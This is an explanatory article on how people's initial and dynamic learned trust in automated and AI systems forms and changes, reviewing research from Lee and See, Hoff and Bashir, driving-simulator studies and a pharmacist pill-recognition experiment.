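# Initial and Dynamic Learned Trust in Automated and AI Systems

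## What are initial and dynamic learned trust?

Initial learned trust is the trust a person has in a particular automated system before using it. Dynamic learned trust is the trust they have in that system after they start using it, and it changes with what the system does. Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir gave them these names in *Trust in automation* (2015), a review of experiments on why people trust machines. Other researchers have since used both concepts in work on driver assistance, drones and AI coding assistants.

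In *Trust in automation* (a 2004 article, not the later review with the same main title), the engineers Lee and See define automation as any technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. They started from the problem that people often rely on such technology when they shouldn't, or fail to when they should. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust matters in both cases because few users can fully understand a complex system, and trust guides what they do when their understanding runs out.

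### Trust, reliance and perceived reliability

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine or another human. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, call this the most widely adopted definition. It does not apply when a person doesn't depend on the machine for any of their goals.

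Defining trust as an attitude settled an old confusion. Earlier researchers had variously defined it as an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See used a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. In this framework, trust is an attitude, and reliance (acting on a system's output, or leaving a task to it) is a behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect the choice. Reliance is therefore fairly noisy evidence of trust.

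Perceived reliability is the user's own estimate of how often the system is right. This belief comes before trust, which is partly based on it. Lee and See list three kinds of information on which people base trust: the system's performance (what it does, including how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Perceived reliability concerns only performance. Two people might both think that a navigation system is right 95% of the time but trust it differently, because one knows that it fails in tunnels and the other doesn't know when to expect errors.

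Researchers do not always keep these concepts apart, often for practical reasons. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had people inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, participants either accepted the drone's automatic inspection, which was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad, or examined the image themselves. Okamura and Yamada define trust as the user's estimate of the probability that the drone will succeed, which is the same as perceived reliability. They could not observe that estimate, so they inferred it from behaviour, because a person who picks the automatic inspection presumably rates the drone's ability above their own.

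This works for detecting bad choices, but it misses wrong estimates that still lead to the right choice. Suppose a participant in fog puts the drone at 60% and her own eyes at 75%. She inspects by hand, which is the right decision, so the method detects no error, even though her estimate of the drone is ten points too high.

Her case also illustrates calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can actually do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, which can lead to misuse, and "distrust" (many later authors say "undertrust") for trust that falls short of them, which can lead to disuse, as in the paper mills. On this view, more trust is not always better, and low trust is the good outcome for a drone that is right half the time. Walker and colleagues complain that some researchers still aim for as much trust as possible, whatever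 the technology.

A person's trust can also be right on average but of little use. Lee and See say trust has poor resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, as when a programmer trusts a strong and a weak coding assistant about equally. They use "specificity" for how closely trust follows the separate functions of a system, or changes in its capability from moment to moment. A driver whose trust has high specificity trusts the car's lane-keeping more on a dry motorway than in snow.

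### Hoff and Bashir's three layers

By 2015, researchers had run many experiments on trust in automation, with different machines and tasks, but had no agreed way to organise the factors they had found. Hoff and Bashir reviewed the research from January 2002 to June 2013. They included a paper only if it reported an experiment in which people interacted with an automated system to achieve a goal, and the experimenters measured how trust, or trust-related behaviour, varied with something else. That left 101 papers with 127 studies.

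The review only includes studies in which people interacted with a system, which excludes those in which people only read about one and said how far they would trust it. Its evidence on trust before use therefore comes from people who went on to use the system. The review also accepts measures of trust-related behaviour, so it combines measurements of trust as an attitude with measurements of reliance.

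The reviewers sorted the variation in trust into three layers: dispositional, situational and learned. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (Borg, 2024), which applies the model to AI tools for rewriting program code, traces this division to older work by the researchers Stephen Marsh and Mark Dibben.

Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in general. It varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances of the moment, including external factors, such as the difficulty of the task, and factors internal to the user, such as mood and self-confidence.

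Hoff and Bashir divide learned trust, which concerns a particular system, into initial and dynamic learned trust. Okamura and Yamada describe these as trust before interacting with a system and trust formed during an interaction. *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017) reports that initial learned trust consists of any knowledge of the system that the user acquired before interacting with it, such as knowledge of its reputation or brand. Borg also includes experience with similar systems and insight into the technology. Yu and colleagues describe dynamic learned trust as evolving while the user interacts with the system and learns how reliable, predictable and useful it is.

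In Borg's simplified version of the model, dispositional, situational and initial learned trust exist before the user starts using the system. They produce an "initial reliance strategy", the user's first decision about how much to leave to the system. That strategy affects how well the user and the system perform together. The user observes the result, and dynamic learned trust changes. This changes reliance, which affects the next result, forming a closed loop.

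### One driver and one car

Suppose that a woman with a long commute is about to get a car that can steer, brake and overtake by itself on motorways. A colleague who owns the same model recommends it. Her previous car had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and it served her well. She also reads the relevant chapter of the manual. The trust that she forms from all this is initial learned trust. If she is also someone who thinks well of machines generally, that part is dispositional, and it probably counts for most now, while she has little else to go on. (Lee and See cite research on trust between people in which predisposition matters most in ambiguous situations and matters less as the relationship progresses.)

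The dealer then takes her for a demonstration. He sits at the wheel with her beside him, and the car overtakes two lorries without trouble. Her trust goes up. She still hasn't used the car herself, so most researchers would presumably call her trust initial.

On Monday she switches the system on herself for the first time. As Walker and colleagues point out, her initial learned trust and her dynamic learned trust are the same at that moment, because she has no experience of her own yet. Her initial reliance strategy is to keep her hands on the wheel. By the end of the week, after several quiet trips, her dynamic learned trust has risen and she relies on the car more, letting it handle overtaking while she watches. When it rains heavily one evening, she drives home manually. This change reflects situational trust, since her general opinion of the system is the same as before.

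The following Thursday, glare from the side of a white lorry interferes with the sensors, and the car slows down and stops on the hard shoulder. Her dynamic learned trust drops. At home she looks up the fault and finds that other owners have had it and that the manufacturer has promised to fix it. On Friday morning she has to decide again whether to switch the system on.

### Where initial trust ends

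Most of this story is easy to label, but the demonstration and the Friday morning are harder because the definitions combine two tests. The time test is whether the trust formed before or after use began. The evidence test is whether the trust rests on what the person has heard and inferred or on performance she has observed. The tests usually give the same label, but they give different labels at the demonstration. Her trust while she is in the passenger seat is initial by the time test but already dynamic by the evidence test, because she has watched the system overtake.

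Friday morning raises the same problem in reverse. She is not using the car when she decides, and some of what she now knows came from strangers, as reputation does. But Thursday's stop, which she experienced herself, is presumably the biggest influence on her. Okamura and Yamada describe learned trust as knowledge from past experiences or from a current interaction, and by Friday the stop is a past experience. One could say that she starts a new interaction with new initial trust, or that one long interaction has continued overnight.

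Initial and dynamic trust are also harder to separate if trust depends on the situation. Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure experience by the number of different situations in which a person has seen the system work, rather than by hours or kilometres. Nine months later, in her first snowfall, the driver knows the car well but has never seen it drive on snow, so she again relies on the manual, other people's reports and analogies with conditions she does know. Although her trust in the car overall is dynamic by any definition, her trust in it on snow looks much more like initial trust.

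Researchers take the first measurement at different points in an experiment. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), in which 240 people each worked on three tasks, uses a fairly strict definition. Its "prior" is the estimate of the AI's accuracy, from 0 to 100, that each person gave on the first trial of a task, before any feedback. Even this measure has two limitations. The question is about accuracy, so the answer reflects perceived reliability, and people who reach the second or third task have already worked through at least one other.

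Yu and colleagues measured trust later. Their 21 participants judged drinking glasses with the help of four simulated quality monitors in turn, for 30 trials each. In every trial, participants rated their trust after seeing whether the glass was really faulty. The researchers averaged the ratings over five trials at a time to smooth the curve, so the first plotted value already reflects five observed outcomes. The initial trust they report in the three imperfect monitors, around 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, therefore includes some dynamic learned trust. Everyone had also started with 30 trials on a monitor that never made a mistake. That experience with a similar system is part of initial learned trust in the three later monitors.

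Practice trials have a comparable effect. In 2019 Johannes Kraus and colleagues at Ulm University reported a driving-simulator experiment in which 31 people rated their trust in an automated car on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.59 before any contact with the car. During practice, the car overtook by itself, handed control back to the driver and had a harmless malfunction. Afterwards the average was 4.96, and the researchers used this rating as the baseline for the drive that followed. Among participants whose car worked without fault on that drive, trust rose from 4.61 before practice to 4.88 after it and 5.72 at the end of the drive, so about a quarter of the rise came before the baseline was measured. Treating the baseline as trust before use would overstate how much these people trusted the car based on prior information and understate how much they learned from experience.

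The word "initial" can also refer to a period of use. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) describes an "initial trust-building phase" in which people drive with an automated system that works reliably, and their trust gradually rises. In Hoff and Bashir's terms, trust throughout this phase is dynamic learned trust. The same paper also uses "initial" for the level of trust people start with.

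Another mistake is to compare measurements of two different things. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people rated their trust in AI in general before the study and their trust in a specific chatbot after talking to it. The averages were 3.57 and 3.85. The paper suggests that interaction increased trust, which may be true, but the first figure is close to dispositional trust, and nobody asked the participants what they expected of the chatbot before their first message. Their average rating of it might already have been 3.85, in which case the conversation did not raise it. Testing this would have required a third measurement, of trust in the chatbot just before use.

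The labels alone are therefore a poor guide for comparing studies. It is more useful to know what participants had seen of the system when they answered, and whether the question was about that system, AI in general or a success rate.

### Trust as an updating loop

Kraus and colleagues based their experiment on a revised model that combines the ideas of Lee and See with those of Hoff and Bashir and makes the boundary less important. Before use, information such as marketing creates expectations of how the system will behave, and initial learned trust is the resulting attitude. During use, the person keeps comparing those expectations with the system's perceived performance, including anything shown on its display. Each comparison adjusts the person's trust, and this updated trust, called dynamic learned trust, carries over into the next comparison.

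The model explains this process in terms of beliefs, much as Ajzen and Fishbein's framework does. Early in use, trust depends on what the person believes about the system's competence, predictability and reliability, and new information changes trust by changing these beliefs. Prior knowledge and personality continue to matter because they affect how the person interprets what the system does. A driver who knows that glare can trigger an emergency stop may take Thursday's incident as a sign that the safety system is working, while a driver who doesn't know this sees a car that stops for no reason.

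On this account, initial trust is the starting point of the loop. The dealer's demonstration and a practice drive provide early evidence, and the driver's trust on Friday is Thursday's trust updated by an evening of reading. Researchers still have to say when they first measured trust, but it matters less whether they call that measurement initial or dynamic.

Walker and colleagues, including Kraus, later proposed grouping dispositional and initial learned trust as "expectations", and situational and dynamic learned trust as "calibration". Calibration includes everything a person learns by interacting with a specific system in various situations. (Here the word means the process of adjusting trust, whereas Lee and See use it for the match between trust and capability.) Their main complaint about the 2015 model, however, was about the boundary between situational and learned trust. Researchers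 interpret these two terms differently or use them interchangeably, although a driver's learned trust develops from the particular situations she experiences.

Under the regrouping, a practice drive belongs to calibration because it is interaction, while a demonstration with the dealer at the wheel seems to stay with expectations. Reading about a fault that one has already experienced remains hard to classify.

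In 2019, Kraus and colleagues wrote that Hoff and Bashir's theory had yet to be empirically validated, and said much the same of Lee and See's model. Hoff and Bashir's review sorted the findings of 127 studies into layers of trust. This shows that the findings can be sorted this way, but the review did not test whether people's trust divides along the same lines. The Ulm simulator studies did test predictions from the revised model, for example that trust rises while a car works well, falls after a malfunction and then recovers. The results matched these predictions, but they could also have come from people who held a single belief about the car and revised it after each event.

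## What shapes trust before first use?

The commuter's initial trust in her new car came from a colleague's recommendation, her old cruise control, and the manual. These are examples of the three main sources of initial learned trust: reputation, experience with similar systems, and knowledge of how the system works.

People can use such information in two ways, which Lee and See call analytic and analogical. They use it analytically when they read a test result and reason about whether the system deserves trust. They use it analogically when they see a familiar brand and trust the system about as much as the brand's other products. Analogical judgment takes less effort, and the information it uses is easier to get. Pfeuffer (2026) points out that to find out in detail how trustworthy an AI product is, a person has to read the legal small print and the documentation and then search for whatever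 they leave out.

First impressions matter partly because people act on them. *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust* (Cui, Tu and Itoh, 2023) cites an experiment by Merritt and Ilgen with an automatic weapons detector. People who trusted the detector more at first also chose to use it more, and still trusted it more after working with it. This is a correlation, though, and a general tendency to trust machines would also produce it.

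### Reputation

Cui and colleagues studied whether trust in a car maker carries over to its self-driving cars. In June 2020 they asked 206 Japanese drivers to imagine that each of nine well-known makers would sell a car that could drive on any road without supervision. No such car was on sale, so the answers can't reflect experience of using one. For each brand, the drivers rated from 1 to 7 their trust in the brand and then their trust in its self-driving car.

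Ratings of a brand and of its imagined car had a correlation of 0.65, which held for both men and women and did not vary with age. Part of the correlation probably comes from people who rate everything highly, and from asking both sets of questions in one sitting. The differences between brands are better evidence that trust carries over, because the same people rated all nine. The most trusted brand averaged 4.75 and the least trusted 3.15, a gap of 1.60 points. Their imagined cars averaged 3.91 and 3.08, a gap of 0.83, so about half of the most trusted brand's advantage carried over to its car. Even that car scored slightly below the midpoint of the scale.

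In a second survey, 103 drivers wrote down the first words that came to mind about five of the brands. They gave 163 usable words for the most trusted brand and only 49 for the least trusted, so low trust may partly have meant that people knew little about the maker. One brand was an exception, with 132 words but middling trust, and nearly a quarter of its words concerned recent misconduct at the company. The misconduct may have lowered trust, though this explanation is tentative because it rests on one brand. It fits the idea of analogical judgement, since people who judge a car by its maker will trust it less after misconduct, even if the misconduct has nothing to do with the quality of the company's software.

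A survey can't separate a brand's reputation from everything else people associate with it. In an online experiment by Kraus, Forster and colleagues (*Two Routes to Trust Calibration*), 519 people read about an automated driving system before any use. The maker had a below-average, average or above-average reputation, and a one-page report described an invented test in which the system was either reliable or unreliable. Both the brand and the report affected trust. People who enjoy thinking problems through relied more on the report than others. However, Cui and colleagues mention a study by Forster and others in which reliability information affected trust but brand reputation did not. A brand's effect may be fairly small when people also have a test result.

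A single word can also give an adviser a reputation. Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann studied the effect of an adviser's "pedigree" by describing the adviser as an expert or a novice. Madhavan's dissertation, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization* (2005), compared human and automated advisers with each description. Her first study found a bias in favour of automation. In the second, people screened airline luggage and saw how accurate the advice was. They depended more on a "novice" machine than on a "novice" human. When an "expert" machine made errors, however, their dependence on it dropped significantly compared with their dependence on an "expert" human, because the label had raised expectations that the machine failed to meet.

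Later experiments found the opposite bias. In *Who's the real expert here?*, people chose a route for a military convoy through an area with roadside bombs and insurgents. They trusted the human adviser more, except when the automated adviser was described as having a far greater pedigree. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues used a simulated medical X-ray task and introduced the support as an AI, an expert or a novice. In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues summarise this pattern as lower trust in AI than in human experts, both before and after errors. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* also reports that people did not presume an AI to be nearly faultless in the first task it examined.

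I think the labels explain the disagreement better than the type of task does. People may expect machines to be better at spotting objects in an image than at choosing a safe road, but reading X-rays is also a visual task.

Rieger and colleagues compared a human whose expertise was stated with an AI whose expertise was not, so part of the gap may be a pedigree effect. The term "AI" may also suggest different things to people now than "automated aid" did in 2005.

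Some descriptions have no visible effect. *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, a randomised trial, introduced a decision aid to three groups in different ways and found no differences between the framings. All 494 participants first judged for themselves whether a case needed medical care, and then received advice that contradicted them. About 78% followed it, which is a high level of reliance given that they had no record of the aid's accuracy. The wording of the introduction doesn't explain that reliance.

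### Experience with similar systems

The commuter's old cruise control worked well, so she expects the new car to work well too. How far she should expect this depends on what the two systems have in common. Suppose that she thinks driver-assistance systems are right 90% of the time on average, and that her old one was right 98% of the time. A sensible expectation for the new one is

expected reliability = 90 + s × (98 − 90),

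where s is the share of the old system's advantage that should carry over, from 0 to 1. If both cars have the same sensors and software, s is close to 1 and she should expect almost 98%. If they share only a product name, s is close to 0 and her old car tells her almost nothing. The same sum works for failures, with the old system below the average.

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found that people generalize a failure from one algorithm to another more readily than from one person to another. Their 13 studies had 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news story, based on a real case, about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely another algorithm was to make wrong calculations for the state of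 Kentucky, and the second group rated the same for another person. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. In a similar study with people who had worked or trained in technology, the averages were 5.30 and 4.78.

Such a gap could arise because people expect algorithms to be worse on average, or because they think algorithms have more in common with each other than people do (a higher s). Longoni and colleagues favour the second explanation. In a study with 502 people, they told everyone that 35–40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate, to give both groups the same starting point. The gap remained, at 5.44 against 4.77. Participants also rated algorithms as more alike than people, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap. Scores on a 16-question quiz about AI made no difference, which is plausible because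 someone can understand algorithms without knowing whether two states, such as Michigan and Arkansas, bought the same one.

A further study directly changed how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read that the states used different contractors and that their algorithms had very little in common. These participants gave the second algorithm an average rating of 4.64, compared with 5.28 among those who didn't read this and 4.45 for a person. A general dislike of algorithms should have persisted despite this information. However, the wording came close to giving participants the conclusion. The gap between the algorithm and the person also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a human who made the final decision.

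Everyone in these studies read about a failure before giving a rating, so the results show that people generalise more from algorithms than from humans, but not how much one algorithm's failure lowers trust in another. The effect may still matter in practice. Parents and pregnant women who had read about an algorithm's errors were less willing to apply for family benefits that another algorithm would calculate. On a scale where 7 meant "unlikely to apply", they averaged 3.97, against 2.93 for those who had read about a person's errors.

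Longoni and colleagues call this overgeneralising, because government agencies get their algorithms from many contractors or build their own. The term is fair when the systems are unrelated. But when two agencies run the same software, a failure in one is a good reason to distrust the other, and the public usually can't tell which case applies. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) proposes that people can judge trustworthiness accurately only when relevant cues are available and they notice them and use them well. A car buyer, for example, can easily see a car's brand but can rarely check whether it shares sensors with another car, which would be much more informative.

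People also have to judge which tasks are similar, and they tend to use human standards. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a paper on lab experiments in which people read too much into an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy and its successes on tasks that humans find hard. The inference would be reasonable for a human adviser, because someone who can't do simple sums probably can't do a tax return either, but an AI's abilities may not follow the same pattern. A person who watches a chatbot fail a child's riddle may then refuse its help with a translation that it would have done well.

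### From one component to the whole system

The same problem comes up within a single product. Suppose the commuter whose car stopped on the hard shoulder is wondering whether to try its automatic parking for the first time. Researchers call her trust component-specific if the fault lowers her trust only in the motorway function, and system-wide if it also lowers her trust in the parking.

*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews mixed evidence on whether trust in one component of a system affects trust in the others. In the 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed, and found that trust in one subsystem could change without affecting trust in the others. Later experiments with cockpit gauges and drones mostly found a "pull-down"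 effect, in which one component's unreliability lowered trust in that component and, to a lesser extent, in the reliable ones. The effect persisted even when Kluck and colleagues gave four drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes to help people tell them apart.

Lopez and colleagues had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the rest had a different one for each room. Everything worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. Over the next 48, the living-room lights worked only 60% of the time, while the lights in the other rooms always worked.

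With four voices, trust in the living-room lights fell from 45 to 24 out of 100, and trust in the other rooms did not change significantly. With one voice, trust in the living room fell from 47 to 21, but trust in the other rooms rose from about 46 to 65, the reverse of a pull-down. Perhaps the other rooms looked better by comparison. The students may also have taken time to notice how reliable those rooms were, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the four-voice group saw the same perfect performance and its ratings of those rooms did not rise significantly.

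The number of voices also did not affect how often students used each room's automation, so it changed their reports more than their behavior. The students had an easy task and plenty of time, whereas people in many of the pull-down experiments were under time pressure or had a second task, and may have had little attention for judging each component separately. Participants in all of these experiments had already used the components they were rating, so the results are only indirect evidence about a function someone has never tried, such as the commuter's automatic parking.

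### Knowledge of the system

The manual gave the commuter several kinds of information. Johannes Kraus's dissertation, *Psychological processes in the formation and calibration of trust in automation* (2020), sorts such information into five categories of "trust cue". A trust cue is any evidence from which a person can infer how trustworthy something is. *More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) lists the categories, three of which match Lee and See's purpose, process and performance.

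| Trust cue | What it concerns | Example for the commuter's car |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | What others think of the system or its maker | Her colleague recommends it |
| Purpose | What the designers built it to do | It is meant for motorways |
| Process | How it works | It uses cameras, which glare can blind |
| Performance | How well it does its job | It did well in a published test |
| Appearance | How it looks and sounds | The display is clear and calm |

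Someone who knows a system's purpose knows where to expect it to work. The commuter has no reason to trust a motorway system on a country lane. Purpose may also lead people to trust a machine less carefully, because they think about the benefits it offers them. *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* argues that people commonly assume a machine is perfect until they have evidence about its abilities, and that this focus on benefits may be the reason. Its example is ChatGPT, whose output many users trusted before they learned that it could invent references. But starting trust isn't always high. The Japanese drivers rated even the best brand's self-driving car below the midpoint, and the students in the smart home gave the lights less than 50 out of 100 after 12 trials without an error.

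Knowledge of process is useful mainly because it helps a person predict failures. A driver who knows that the car's cameras work badly in glare can trust the car at noon and take over at sunset. However, a description can also raise trust without helping people predict failures. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Madhavan had 40 students look for knives in 400 X-ray images of luggage with the help of an automated aid. The aid was right 70% of the time in one half of the task and 90% in the other. One group knew only that they would have an automated aid. The other group read about how the aid was developed and what it did, and also that it was new and its credibility was not yet established.

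The students rated their trust after each half. The average was 6.90 in the group with the description and 5.59 in the group without. These ratings came after use, but both groups worked with equally reliable aids, so the difference presumably came from the description. The aid's actual reliability had a smaller effect, with average trust at 5.77 for 70% reliability and 6.72 for 90%. Madhavan nevertheless concludes that accuracy had the stronger influence, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

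The description did not show that the aid was accurate. Madhavan suggests that knowing about the aid's features made people feel they understood and controlled it. When the aid was 70% reliable, students given the description accepted 74% of its "no knife" verdicts, while those without it accepted 63%. At 90% reliability the groups did not differ. Madhavan describes the students given the description as using the aid more appropriately. But nobody in the experiment screened luggage without the aid, so it isn't clear that these students were right to follow the 70% reliable aid more often.

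A track record is more direct evidence, and the invented test reports in the experiment by Kraus and colleagues affected trust before any use. The value of a track record depends on where its figures come from. A buyer who saw only the fair-weather figure for Okamura and Yamada's pothole drone would trust it far too much in fog. Process knowledge helps because someone who knows that the drone relies on a camera has a reason to ask about the weather.

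Appearance affects people even if they make no effort to learn about a system, and may do so partly through their feelings. Miller and colleagues had a humanoid household robot approach people in a laboratory, and measured trust before and during the encounter. People who were generally more inclined to trust automation trusted the robot more at first, and how anxious they felt accounted for part of this link in the analysis. One explanation is that people treat their nervousness as information about the robot. The experiment did not vary the robot's looks, so it can't show which features make people anxious. But it suggests that two people who have read the same description of a robot may trust it to different degrees at first because one of them finds it unnerving.

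## How does trust change during use?

John Lee and Neville Moray's experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant also produced an early record of how trust changes from one trial to the next. Operators ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), each person completed 10 training trials and 50 further trials over three days, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately.

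Trust rose slowly while the pump worked, dropped sharply at each fault, and then recovered. Lee (1992) reports in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that the effects of both brief and continuous faults lasted for several trials.

### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray fitted a time-series model to the ratings, which means that the model predicts each value partly from the value before it. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce the equation:

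T(now) = 0.570 × T(before) + 0.062 × P(now) − 0.013 × P(before) − 0.740 × F(now) + 0.296 × F(before)

T is trust on the 10-point scale, and "before" refers to the previous trial. P is the performance of the operator and the plant together, as a percentage of the best possible. F is the size of the fault. It is 0 when there is no fault and otherwise ranges from 1, when a pump strays from the operator's setting by 15%, to 4, when it strays by 35%.

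With performance held at 80% and no faults, trust in the model settles at 9.1. If the largest fault then occurs for a single trial, trust drops to 6.2 and recovers to 8.6 and 8.8 on the next two trials. If the fault continues, trust falls to 6.2, 5.6 and 5.4 over the first three trials and eventually settles at about 5.0. (A real fault would also lower performance, which would reduce trust further.) The operators in the model therefore regain most of their trust fairly quickly after a brief fault. When a pump stays faulty, their trust falls most at first and then levels off, so they still trust the pump to some extent.

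The equation goes back only one trial because, as Raeth and Reising explain, adding the trial before that did not improve the fit. Older events still affect trust in the model through the previous trial's trust, but their influence shrinks by 43% with each trial, leaving only 6% after five trials.

Taken literally, the equation implies that initial learned trust hardly matters after a few minutes of work. If two operators start three points apart in trust, perhaps because one has heard good things about the plant, and then see exactly the same events, the equation puts them less than 0.2 points apart after five trials.

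Lee's later experiments are a reason not to take it literally. He used a related model, which included self-confidence as well as trust, to predict how much operators used the three automatic controllers. The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use, but only when it included "individual biases", which are lasting differences between operators that recent events don't explain. These biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation. Something operators brought with them to the plant therefore continued to affect at least their behaviour over many trials.

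### Three regularities

Yang and colleagues describe three regularities in how trust changes, based on the plant experiment and later ones. The first, continuity, is that trust at any moment is close to trust a moment earlier, rising a little after a success and falling after a failure. The second, negativity bias, is that a failure lowers trust by more than a success raises it. The third, stabilisation, is that an average person's trust settles over repeated use of the same system.

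The early evidence for negativity bias came from experiments with few failures. Lee and Moray's experiment had two faults in 50 trials, and Manzey and colleagues' had one or two failures alongside 20 successes. A rare failure might hurt trust simply because it is rare, so Yang and colleagues ran an experiment in which people saw up to 12 failures in 40 trials.

The 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. They were then shown 40 pairs of pictures. For each pair, they chose the picture they thought they had seen, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice, and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time,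 depending on the group. Participants knew that the aid made mistakes, but not how often.

The change in trust depended on whether the aid was right, but also on how the participant had done:

| First choice | Aid | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
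| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

All six changes are reliably different from zero. Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in units of its standard deviation, ranges from 0.92 to 1.48 for the increases and from 0.85 to 1.10 for the decreases. Conventionally, values above 0.8 count as large. Yang and colleagues also found that losses were bigger than gains in cases that differed only in whether the aid was right, with effects of 0.66 and 0.62.

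On a simple average of the table's rows, trust rises about 1.6 points after each success and falls 4.3 after each failure. At those rates, it takes nearly three successes to make up for one failure, and trust holds steady if the aid is right about 73% of the time. This estimate is rough, but it fits the experiment by Yu and colleagues in which people inspected drinking glasses. Participants' trust fell steadily when the quality monitor was right 70% of the time, but not when it was right 80% or 90% of the time.

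The word "bias" may be too strong, though. Someone who expects an aid to be right 70% of the time learns more from a failure than from a success, because the failure is further from what they expected. If they adjust their estimate by the same fraction of the difference each time, a failure will move it 70/30, or 2.3, times as far as a success. The ratio in the table is about 2.7. Average trust at the end was between 57 and 82 in the three groups, so if those ratings are anything like estimates of reliability, surprise could account for most of the asymmetry. But if this explanation is right, failures should have reduced trust more in the group with the 90% reliable aid, and Yang and colleagues found no effect of reliability on the size of the changes. With 75 people divided among three reliability levels, however, they could have missed a modest effect.

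The other differences in the table are smaller. When the aid was right, trust rose more if the participant had first been wrong (d = 0.53), which makes sense because that is when the aid's help was useful. When the aid was wrong, trust fell more if the final answer was also wrong (d = 0.36). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, since the aid's mistake is the same whether or not it leads to a wrong answer. But participants may instead have lost more trust because they had just acted on the aid's bad advice. There were only two pictures to choose from, so a participant who started with the right answer and ended with the wrong one must have switched to follow the aid, while one who ended with the right answer had ignored it. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

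Before this experiment began, people answered questions about their propensity to trust machines in general. Their answers did not predict how much their trust changed after any one trial. But after all 40 trials, people who had scored 10 points higher on propensity still trusted the aid about 4.5 points more, after taking its reliability into account. This is hard to reconcile with an equation in which old influences almost vanish after five trials. One would expect it if people started at different levels of trust and then changed by similar amounts, although people who are generally more trusting might also settle at a higher level wherever they start.

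### Pharmacists and pill recognition

Most participants in such experiments are students or online workers doing simple tasks. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, tested the same patterns with 50 licensed pharmacists, who compared a picture of the pills in a vial with a picture of the prescribed pills. The AI was a real image-recognition model that normally identifies 98.5% of pills correctly. The researchers chose images that included more of its natural mistakes, which lowered its accuracy to 79%. Each pharmacist checked 200 vials with the AI and 100 without it, and rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each AI-assisted vial.

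All three regularities appeared. Trust after each vial was closely correlated with trust after the previous one, and the correlation weakened as the vials got further apart. Correct predictions changed trust by 2.98 points on average and incorrect ones by 15.80, so an error changed trust about five times as much as a success. Under the surprise account above, this would be reasonable for someone who expected the AI to be right about 84% of the time, which is close to its actual accuracy.

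The pharmacists also settled down. Each error moved their trust by about 0.4 points less than the previous error, so the twentieth cost nearly 8 points less than the first. Successes lost their effect too, by about 0.04 points each time. This matters for how one reads the averages. With 79 correct and 21 incorrect predictions, changes of 2.98 and 15.80 add up to a loss of 96 points over 100 vials, enough to take someone from complete trust to almost none. An average step is therefore a poor guide to a whole session. The size of a step depends on when it comes, and someone who already has little trust can't lose much more. (Kim and colleagues also left the most extreme changes out of the analysis.)

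The study mainly examined when the AI should show its prediction. In one set of 100 vials, the prediction was visible from the start. In another, it appeared only if it conflicted with the pharmacist's decision. Trust changed by an average of 15.8 points with these interruptions, compared with 6.1 when the prediction was always visible and 2.8 when it stayed hidden because it matched the pharmacist's decision. Most of this difference probably comes from the AI's errors rather than the interruptions themselves. Pharmacists are usually right, so predictions that conflict with their decisions will mostly be wrong, and the AI was in fact wrong in 837 of its 1,031 interruptions.

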